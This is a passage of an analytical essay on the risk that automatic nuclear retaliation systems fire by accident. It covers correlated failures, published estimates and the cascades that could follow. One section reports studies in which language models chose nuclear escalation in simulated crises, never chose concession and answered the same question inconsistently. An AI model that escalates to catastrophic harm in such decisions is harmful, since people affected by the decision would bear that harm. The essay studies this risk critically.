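The three-condition machine seems much safer because three unlikely things have to happen at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaders keep it switched on 5 per cent of the time, that its sensors wrongly indicate explosions 0.1 per cent of the time, and that its link to the leadership is down 1 per cent of the time. If these are independent of one another, the chance that all three hold at a given moment is

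0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million. That is about 16 seconds per year.

But they are not independent, because leaders switch the machine on when they fear an attack. In a crisis, conventional bombs may shake the ground near the sensors, and bombs or hackers may cut the link. Suppose that while the machine is on, its sensors wrongly indicate explosions 1 per cent of the time and the link is down 20 per cent of the time. The chance becomes

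0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. That is 200 times as high, and comes to about 53 minutes per year. The machine may be just as reliable in peacetime as its designers believed. Their mistake was to multiply peacetime averages for a machine that operates only in a crisis.

The chance could be higher still if one event causes both of the last two conditions, such as an earthquake that shakes the sensors and also breaks the cable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If every false sign of an explosion came from an event that also cut the link, checking the link would add no protection, and the chance would rise to 5 in 10,000.

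These figures are shares of time, so the number of accidental firings per year would also depend on how long each coincidence lasted, and even a brief one would be enough to trigger a machine that fires instantly.

### Whether complex systems must have accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the organization running them. A system is complex in his sense if its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene.

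Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley examined aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people operate dangerous technology every day with few serious accidents. They attributed the low accident rate to constant training, backup equipment, leaders who put safety first, and staff who are allowed to stop an operation when something looks wrong.

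Both sides can find support in the American false alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people caught the machine's error. NORAD also seems to have learned from experience, since it launched fighters in November 1979 but not the following June.

The causes of the alarms fit Perrow's theory better, because a precaution set off each one. The alarm of November 1979 came from software for testing the computers. The false warning of 3 June 1980 travelled in messages meant to check that the lines worked, and the alarm of 6 June came from NORAD's search for the fault.

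In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. He argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. Sagan also thought the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

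Automatic retaliation looks dangerous on either theory. The high-reliability school relies heavily on people noticing that something is wrong, and an automatic system removes them from the last step. After the alarms of June 1980, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned President Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert. He was confident that nothing irreversible would follow, but only because people would be reading the data, so he could not have given the same reassurance about an automatic system. The operators of such a system also could not learn from daily practice, as the crew of an aircraft carrier does.

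Kahn's point about simplicity is the best reply. A machine with one kind of sensor, one link and a fixed rule has few parts that could interact unexpectedly, so Perrow's theory gives less reason to expect an accident. But it also has nothing to check a false reading against, and adding checks would make it more complex. Every design described so far could therefore fire by accident, which is all that premise 3 requires. Neither theory shows how often this would happen, and published estimates of the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war vary widely.

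### What AI would change

AI might make false alarms rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that look faulty. Tools like these might have identified the moon echoes of 1960 or the sunlight of 1983 as false alarms.

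They would have been less useful in 1995, when the radar had detected a real rocket. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context, which an AI system may lack. Older automated systems, which follow fixed rules, have a related weakness, because a nuclear crisis is likely to present situations their designers did not foresee. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems are often reliable in predictable settings, such as an airliner on autopilot, but perform poorly in unforeseen ones.

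*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle nuclear decisions. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and gave them to eight models from American and Chinese developers. In about half of the scenarios, the model decided how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. It could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

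In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Most of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea.

The inconsistency matters more for accidental firing. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. An automatic system that gave different answers to the same evidence could fire on a reading that it had correctly dismissed the day before. Its owner could make the answers more consistent by reducing the randomness in how the model generates text, but the model could still repeat the same wrong answer. The study could not measure how often the models were wrong, because its questions had no correct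 answers. Its multiple-choice options may also have left out what a model would otherwise recommend, and shuffling their order each time may explain some of the disagreement.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in longer crises. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The opponent saw only the resulting action.

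At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems cautious in tests without time pressure could therefore behave very differently when it has ten minutes to respond to a warning.

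Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, in two games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but it had already escalated so far that a single simulated accident turned that action into all-out war. One of those times, it had ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

These results are weak evidence of how often an automatic system would fail. The rules rewarded aggression by giving territory to the side that took the more extreme action. Payne also told the models to play leaders with particular personalities, including an unpredictable risk-taker. And 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Most importantly, the games were about bargaining between rivals and did not measure how often a model would mistake a false alarm for an attack. Still, they show that giving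 an AI discretion over nuclear weapons could add a way to fail that a system with a seismometer and a fixed rule does not have.

### Safeguards and their cost

Almost every safeguard against accidental firing also makes the system more likely to fail to respond to a real attack. An owner who fears a decapitation strike may worry more about that failure than about an accidental launch, and leave the safeguard out.

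A delay gives short-lived errors time to clear. If the conditions for firing had to last for an hour before the machine launched, many brief coincidences of a shaken sensor and a broken link would not cause a launch. But a machine that launches on warning cannot wait that long, because the missiles would land first. A machine that responds after an explosion can wait longer if its weapons and transmitter survive any further attacks.

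Perimeter apparently waited before acting if it detected an explosion but could still reach the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account that puts the wait at probably 15 minutes to an hour. If the system found no further signs of attack in that time, it treated officials as alive and able to give the order themselves. The wait applied only while the link to the General Staff worked, so a false sign of an explosion is more dangerous when that link is down.

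An abort code would let the owner cancel a launch during the delay, but only if the code could reach the system. Engineers usually design machines to stop when a signal is lost. A train's brakes, for example, come on if the air pressure that holds them off fails. A dead hand has to work when nobody can send it a message, so it has to fire when signals stop. If a broken cable made it appear that the leaders were dead, the same break would stop them from sending the abort code. A separate back-up link would help, but an enemy who stole the code could use either link to switch off the retaliation.

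Using several independent sensors can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warnings should be compared with data directly from the sensors before the bombers were alerted. An automatic system could make a similar comparison before firing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false signal on 1 in 100 occasions. If two such sensors must agree, false signals fall to 1 in 10,000, but the system detects only about 90 per cent of attacks. If any two out of three must agree, it detects about 99 per cent and gives a false signal on about 3 in 10,000 occasions. The third sensor makes the system better than a single sensor in both respects, but only if the sensors fail independently, which three seismometers in the same valley would not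 do because they would all respond to the same earthquake.

A government can also ask outsiders to look for weaknesses that the operators have missed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular independent reviews of the risk that nuclear weapons will be used by accident or without authority. Reviewers have usually assumed that the systems behave largely as designed, that people make the important judgments, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions, and an automatic retaliation system is designed to take important judgments away from people.

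Reviews need not delay a launch or weaken retaliation, but they require the owner to show reviewers how the system works. They also work best when engineers can run tests away from the live system. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD built a separate computer centre where engineers could try out changes. A small state might struggle to afford a second command system for testing. An armed movement with a hidden pathogen would also have to find independent reviewers it could trust not to reveal where the pathogen was.

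## How the risk adds up across many systems

The argument's fourth premise is that small chances of an accidental firing add up across owners and years. If all the systems are identical and fail independently, the total is easy to calculate. But real systems would differ in quality, share some faults and change over time, and any of these can change the total severalfold.

### The chance of at least one firing

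Let p be the chance that one automatic retaliation system fires by accident in a given year. The chance that it doesn't fire is then 1 − p. If there are N systems and they fail independently, the chance that none of them fires that year is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. Over T years there are N × T of these factors, so the chance that at least one system fires is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

The number of systems and the number of years have the same effect in this formula. A thousand systems running for one year are as likely to produce a firing as one system running for a thousand years.

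Nobody knows p for any real system. The table uses an invented value of 1 in 10,000 per year.

| Number of systems | Chance of a firing in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 5,000 years |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 4.4% | About 1,100 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | About 10 years |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% | About 2 years |

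The row for two systems does not describe the Cold War, because at most one superpower had an automatic retaliation system then, and people could start a war without it.

Adding the yearly chances for 5,000 systems gives 50 per cent, but the chance of at least one firing in a year is 39 per cent, because some years would have more than one. The average number of firings does add up exactly, to N × T × p. When the total risk is small, this average and the chance of at least one firing are almost the same.

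### How reliable each system would have to be

To keep the total risk constant as the number of systems grows, each system has to become safer in the same proportion. Two systems that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidental launch per year have a combined risk of about 2 in 10,000. For 1,000 systems to have the same combined risk, each would need a yearly chance of 1 in 5 million, which is 500 times lower.

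Owners would have little reason to aim for this. An owner deciding how much to spend on safety would probably look at its own system, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 might seem good enough, even if 998 other actors had bought similar machines.

An owner who did aim for 1 in 5 million could not prove that it had succeeded. To be 95 per cent confident of such a low rate from experience alone, engineers would need about 15 million years of operation without a firing, or 1,000 test copies running for 15,000 years. They could save time by feeding a copy simulated alarms, but they would have to guess how often each kind of alarm really occurs. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. This holds even when engineers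 combine several separately written programs, they argued, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently.

### A few bad systems can supply most of the risk

Some owners would build less reliable systems than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 systems each have a one in a million chance of firing by accident each year, and ten each have a one in 100 chance. The chance that at least one fires is 9.7 per cent a year, about the same as if all 1,000 systems had a one in 10,000 chance. The ten unreliable systems account for 99 per cent of the risk. Removing them would lower the total to 0.1 per cent, while making the other 990 perfect would lower it only to 9.6 per cent.

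Two experiments with missile-defence software found differences on this scale. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, while one failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures.

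In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of the 48 programs that passed the initial 200 tests, 27 never failed in the million cases that followed. The worst failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all failures. A program that fails about once in 100 cases still has roughly a one in eight chance of passing 200 tests, so a short trial can easily miss it.

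The number of owners is therefore a poor guide to the total risk, since 50 careless owners could be more dangerous than 5,000 careful ones. An international effort to reduce the risk would do best to find and fix the worst systems, but a badly built system might look as good as any other before it launched by accident.

### Faults that many systems share

Systems would not fail independently if their owners bought the same warning software or relied on the same commercial satellites. Safety engineers often describe such common-cause failures with the beta factor. As *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains, this is the fraction of each component's failure rate due to events that make the whole group fail.

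Suppose that 1,000 systems each have the same invented chance of 1 in 10,000, and that 90 per cent of it comes from a shared fault. The shared fault then has a chance of 9 in 100,000 per year, and each system has a further chance of 1 in 100,000 of firing by itself. The chance of at least one firing is

1 − (1 − 0.00009) × (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent a year, compared with 9.5 per cent for independent systems. But when the shared fault occurs, all 1,000 fire.

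| Part of each system's risk that is shared | At least one fires, per year | All 1,000 fire together, per year | Average firings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | Practically zero | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.009% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1 |

When systems share faults, the average number of firings stays the same, but the firings bunch together. More years pass without any, and occasionally every system fires in the same year. Shared faults therefore lower the chance of any firing in a given year, but this is much less reassuring once deaths are counted, because many systems can fire together.

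The beta factor simplifies by assuming that a fault affects either one system or all of them. If ten suppliers each served 100 owners, a supplier's fault would fire 100 systems. With 90 per cent of faults still shared, the chance of at least one system firing would be about 1.1 per cent a year. *Per-State Signatures* compares several mathematical models that give the same results for every pair of components but differ in how many tend to fail together. How often two systems fail together is therefore not enough to predict how many of 1,000 would fail at once.

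### How alike programs and AI models fail

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs written by students on a million cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 cases. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed. The researchers had told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but some made the same mistakes anyway. For example, more than one student missed one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

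AI-written programs also shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues found 429 cases in which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. The same error appeared in programs written by different AI systems and in different programming languages.

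Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If most owners bought the best models available, their systems might have many of the same weaknesses.

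Other researchers found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

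Using more varied models seems to help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to measure how differently 38 models put their text together, then gave the models ten standard tests. The most dissimilar pairs had about half as much shared error, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that replacing one model with another reduced shared failures, but whether the replacement came from the same company or a different one made no consistent difference. That comparison used only one replacement of each kind.

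None of these figures is a beta factor for retaliation systems, because the researchers gave every model the same question, whereas a thousand retaliation systems would be watching different places. An earthquake that triggered a false alarm in one system would not reach the sensors of another far away, so two machines with an identical flaw could fire decades apart. They would fire together only if they also shared a trigger, such as a bad software update or false data from a common satellite. Although the studies are good evidence that similar AI systems would have similar weaknesses, they only weakly support the idea that all of them would fire at the same time.

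Shared errors have the opposite effect inside a single system. An owner might ask several AI models to vote on whether an attack has happened, so that one model's mistake cannot cause a launch. As with several sensors, this works best if the models make different mistakes. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Voting did better in the missile-defence experiment, where Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million cases across all possible groups of three programs, against 387 for a single program.

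The mechanism that counts the votes can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding voters cannot bring the system's failure rate below that of this mechanism. An owner who assumes the models fail independently and multiplies their error rates will therefore underestimate p. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns engineers against multiplying in this way when components share a model.

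### When nobody knows the failure rate

If all the owners use the same design, they share the uncertainty about how good it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the design has a serious flaw, which gives every system a 1 per cent chance of firing by accident each year. Otherwise, the design is sound and no system ever fires by accident. The average value of p is then 0.1 per cent.

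Putting this average into the formula for 1,000 systems gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one firing in the first year. The correct answer is about 10 per cent, the chance that the design is flawed, because one of the 1,000 systems will almost certainly fire within the year if it is flawed and none ever will if it is sound. The chance of at least one firing stays at about 10 per cent however many years pass, whereas the formula with the average p would make a firing practically certain within a decade.

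For two systems, the shortcut and the full calculation both give 0.2 per cent. Going from two systems to 1,000 multiplies the first-year risk by about 50 in this example, although there are 500 times as many systems. Using an average p always overstates the chance of at least one firing when the systems share an unknown rate, and the error tends to be largest when there are many systems, which is the case the argument is about.

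A failure rate of exactly zero may be unrealistic for any complicated machine. But if the sound design had a one in a billion chance of firing per year, 1,000 copies would have only a one in a million chance between them, so the result would hardly change. A large number of systems would also quickly reveal a common flaw. In the same example, if 1,000 systems got through the first year without firing, the chance that the design was flawed would fall from one in ten to about one in 200,000.

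### Whether a firing must happen eventually

The formula assumes that p never changes, but owners might improve their systems. If they improve them fast enough, a firing is never certain, even over unlimited time.

Suppose that 1,000 systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by accident in the first year, a rate invented for illustration. The average number of accidental firings that year is 0.1. If owners reduce the rate by 20 per cent every year, the yearly averages are 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 and so on, which add up to 0.5 over all future years. The chance that at least one system ever fires by accident is then 39 per cent. If they reduce it by 10 per cent a year, the sum is 1 and the chance is 63 per cent.

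Slower improvement may only postpone a firing. If the rate fell to half its starting value in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, the chance of a firing would be about 40 per cent after a century and 53 per cent after a thousand years. It would keep rising towards 100 per cent because the sum of these fractions grows without limit.

New owners could cancel out the improvement. If every system became 10 per cent safer each year while the number of systems grew by 10 per cent, the total risk would fall by only 1 per cent a year, and a firing would eventually be almost certain. The rate could also rise as parts wear out or owners grow careless after many quiet years.

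Premise 3 is too weak to support the conclusion that a firing will happen sooner or later. It requires only that each system's failure rate be above zero, which is always true in the example with a 20 per cent yearly reduction. The argument needs the stronger claim that the combined rate will not keep falling fast enough to leave a chance that no firing ever happens. It also needs the systems to stay in service, because governments that dismantled them after 20 years would face only 20 years of risk.

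### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

The most detailed published estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war from false alarms is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. They estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles in the mistaken belief that the other had attacked.

Barrett and colleagues began with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur together for a mistaken launch. A warning system must produce a false alarm, the alarm must reach the country's leaders, and the leaders must decide to launch. In the model, false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate, and the American and Russian rates are added together. They based both rates on American records from 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis was most likely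 to occur about once in 50 years and would last between 13 and 30 days. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

The average result was a 2 per cent chance per year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. In a second version, leaders would never launch outside a crisis, which lowered the average to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. In the main version, crises took up less than 0.2 per cent of the time on average but accounted for about half of the risk. If the same is true of automatic systems, a crisis involving many powers could make all their machines more dangerous at once, even if they shared no parts.

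The hardest number to estimate was the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had explicitly considered it, during the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. They used a statistical rule for events that have never happened. Applied to a single alarm without a launch, the rule gives an average chance of one in three that the next alarm will lead to a launch. This figure reflects a lack of data more than knowledge of how leaders behave. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but think the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many things that could go wrong. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges than to any single value.

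Barrett and colleagues compare their result with that of Martin Hellman, an American engineer, who estimated the chance that deterrence fails as "on the order of one percent per year". Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, including deliberate attack, and does not depend on counting false alarms or guessing how leaders would respond to one. Wallace and colleagues had earlier estimated how likely a serious false alarm was to remain unresolved during a crisis, but not how often crises occur, so their work does not give a yearly risk of war.

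Tegmark mentions guesses about a broader risk, the chance that humanity will wipe itself out in any given year. They range from as low as 1 in 10,000 to 1 per cent or higher. He notes that at 1 per cent, humanity could expect to last about a century. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper for RAND, Barrett again considers wars that begin when a country misreads a training exercise, the weather or a malfunction.

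None of the estimates of nuclear war measures p for an automatic retaliation system, because each includes the decisions of people who can refuse to launch. Dividing a published figure by two to get a rate for each country would not remove the effect of those decisions. The rate could be much higher than 2 per cent for a machine that launched on warning, since no person could refuse, but much lower for one that waited for nuclear explosions, because most of the false alarms in the model would not trigger it.

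### What 40 years without a firing can show

Perimeter's record offers a more direct test, but a weak one. Nobody has reported an accidental firing in its roughly 40 years of service. If its chance of firing accidentally were p per year, the chance of 40 years without an accidental firing would be (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 7.2 per cent. The record therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 7 per cent a year. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of no accidental firing in 40 years would still be about 13 per cent.

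Barrett and colleagues applied the same test to inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They counted 37 years without one, which ruled out only rates above about 8 per cent a year. They acknowledged that many readers would find this too high to be a useful limit.

Perimeter's record is even weaker evidence about a machine that is always on, because the Soviet military planned to activate the system only in a crisis. If it has been on for a total of two years, the record rules out only a chance of accidental launch above about 78 per cent per year of operation. The 7 per cent limit would still apply to Perimeter as its owners have used it, through both calm and tense years. If the system has a crew that can refuse to launch, the record partly reflects the crew's judgement, or the fact that they never had to exercise it.

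Even the 7 per cent limit is about 700 times the rate used in the table of firings. Perimeter's record is consistent with annual risks per system as different as 7 per cent and one in a billion. With 1,000 independent systems, the first would produce about 70 accidental firings a year and the second would produce one every million years on average.

Evidence would build up much faster in a world with 1,000 automatic systems, since every year would add 1,000 system-years of operation. If the systems were independent, thirty years without a firing would be enough to show that the average rate was below about 1 in 10,000 per system per year. But the owners could get this evidence only by keeping the systems in operation, with the risk of an accidental launch still unknown.

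### Snow's ten-year prediction

The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow made an early version of the argument in 1960. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he told his fellow scientists that they knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He predicted this would happen within ten years at most.

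The forecast assumed that there would be no agreement to stop nuclear tests, that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would accelerate, and that other countries would join in. Snow expected China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years. He used the forecast to argue for an arms agreement. He admitted that an agreement was risky, but thought a sane person would choose a limited risk over certain disaster.

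In the ten years after Snow's forecast, no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in an attack. By 1970 his conditions had only partly come true. The arms race had continued, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to test only underground, and China was the only new state to have tested a weapon. A defender of Snow could therefore say that the decade was not a proper test of his forecast.

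But the forecast would have been unjustified even if every condition had been met. Snow's statistical truth applies the formula for at least one firing to bombs. If every bomb has a fixed chance above zero of exploding by accident, and the bombs are independent, then enough bombs over enough years will almost certainly produce an explosion. The formula cannot give a date without a failure rate, which Snow did not supply. If there had been 10,000 bombs throughout the decade (an invented figure), each would have needed about a 1 in 33,000 chance of exploding per year to make the chance of at least one explosion 95 per cent. At 1 in 10 million per year, the chance of an explosion during the decade would have been only 1 per cent.

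Snow also had no reason to treat thousands of bombs as thousands of independent chances of an explosion. Many bombs shared a design and had the same guards. If a design was safe, every copy was safe, so adding copies would not make an explosion inevitable. The far smaller number of different designs and owners would have been a better guide to the risk than the number of bombs.

The lack of explosions did not prove the weapons were safe, either. By 1962, according to New Left Review, there had been 50 known weapons failures without a nuclear detonation. Some people worried about the failures, while others trusted the military's safety techniques. From 50 failures without a detonation, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of any one failure causing a detonation is below about 6 per cent.

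The record is much longer now, but it still fits a wide range of accident rates. By 2026, the eight nuclear states with a known first test date had owned nuclear weapons or devices for a combined total of about 460 years, counting from those tests. None has reported an accidental nuclear explosion. If they all had the same constant accident rate, this would rule out only rates above about 0.65 per cent per owner per year. At that rate, a world of 1,000 independent owners would have a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one accidental explosion every year. At one in a million per owner per year, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Both figures are for weapons under human control, so neither shows what would happen if machines could launch them.

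## What one accidental firing would set off

The argument's fifth premise is that one accidental firing is a catastrophe. This is true by definition for a doomsday machine of the kind Kahn imagined, because the first firing kills everyone. A national arsenal would probably not kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats to human survival, describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. For anything less than a doomsday machine, the death toll depends on what the system launches and whether other systems fire in response.

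### A national arsenal fired at preset targets

Even a small part of a large arsenal could kill millions. Forrow, Blair and colleagues (1998), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that an accidental launch by one Russian submarine against the United States would kill about 6.8 million people in firestorms, including 3.2 million in New York. In their scenario, the submarine carries 16 missiles, each with four 100-kiloton warheads (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Four missiles fail, and the 48 warheads on the other 12 missiles hit eight urban areas. They thought fallout might kill even more people, but that nobody could estimate the number reliably.

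An automatic system might launch a whole arsenal, and Russia and the United States each have almost 1,800 deployed warheads. In *Plan A*, a simulation by the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, a war between the two countries kills or injures more than 90 million people within a few hours. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* breaks this down into 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured, excluding deaths from fallout. Both sides fire in the simulation, so a single accidental firing without retaliation would probably kill fewer people at first.

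### The dispute over nuclear winter

More people might die of hunger than in the explosions. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. The resulting cold and darkness, known as nuclear winter, would ruin harvests around the world.

*Extinction of the human species* cites one group's estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The higher estimate is based on 4,400 warheads hitting urban targets, more than all nine nuclear states now have deployed. In the group's smallest case, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons hit urban targets in India and Pakistan, killing 27 million people directly and leaving 255 million without food by the end of the second year. The review also cites Reisner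 and colleagues, who expect less soot and a milder outcome.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties about what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. The review included no new modelling, but it proposed scenarios for others to model. In the largest, only 400 of 2,000 warheads explode in or near urban areas. If that is realistic, models that put every warhead on an urban target probably overestimate the soot.

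Ross points out that the scientists who predict severe cooling mostly work at universities and civilian agencies, while the sceptics mostly work at American nuclear weapons laboratories. He suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced the sceptics' judgement. That is a good reason to check the sceptics' assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how high the soot would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

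If the severe models are right, an accidental firing of a large arsenal could cause famine in neutral countries and in the owner's own country, even if nobody retaliated. If the sceptics are right, most of the deaths would be in the countries attacked. Either way, premise 5 is true of a large arsenal fired at cities, whether or not a cascade follows.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 additional deaths from skin cancer over the following century. A war between the United States and Russia would produce so much soot that it would initially block ultraviolet radiation, and skin cancer deaths would fall. These estimates leave out deaths from the war itself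 and from famine, which could be thousands of times as numerous.

### A small power's single weapon

A small power's system might have only one bomb to fire. *The Uncertain Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, considers a one- to ten-kiloton bomb exploding near the ground in a city. At ten kilotons, the blast could destroy buildings up to about 1.5 km away and break windows up to 4.7 km away. Tall buildings could change this pattern, and fires could add to the damage. The laboratory warns that the uncertainty in such estimates may equal or exceed the expected damage.

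Hellman, the American engineer who estimated the yearly risk that deterrence fails, thinks a nuclear terrorist attack would be unlikely to kill 100,000 people. He expects a full-scale nuclear war to kill over a billion, at least 10,000 times as many. But a larger bomb on a crowded city could kill more than 100,000 people. In Forrow and colleagues' scenario, firestorms kill an average of about 142,000 people per warhead.

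A single bomb could therefore cause one of the worst disasters in a country's history without endangering the rest of the world. It would cause a global catastrophe only if it set off other weapons. An engineered pathogen, however, could spread to other countries even if nobody retaliated.

### How one firing leads to another

Suppose country A's automatic system fires by accident and destroys a city in country B. B's own system detects a flash, a tremor and radiation, and loses contact with the capital. These readings are all correct, but they would be the same if A had attacked on purpose, so B's system fires.

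B's system may also fire at the wrong country. A seismometer can detect an explosion but not who caused it. Radar can trace a missile's path, but the path of a missile from a submarine leads back only to open sea, and a bomb in a lorry leaves no path. A system that cannot identify the attacker has to use a preset list of targets, which its owner probably drew up with a main rival in mind. If that rival is country C, B's system attacks C, which had nothing to do with the explosion. C's system then detects a real attack and fires at its own preset targets, which may include country D.

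Only A's firing was accidental. A cascade can therefore begin with one faulty system and continue through many that work exactly as designed.

Preset target lists can cover many countries. The American environmental group NRDC (2001) estimated that the US list of nuclear targets had about 2,500 sites, with about 2,000 in Russia, 300 to 400 in China and 100 to 200 elsewhere. An American president could choose among them, but an automatic system with a similar list and no way to identify the attacker might fire at all of them and so bring several other countries into the war.

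A chain of retaliation can also pass through countries that have not automated anything. Forrow and colleagues warned that even an accidental attack might prompt retaliation and lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this could begin before any weapon explodes. One side responds to a false alarm, the other detects the response and takes its own measures, and those measures seem to confirm the original alarm.

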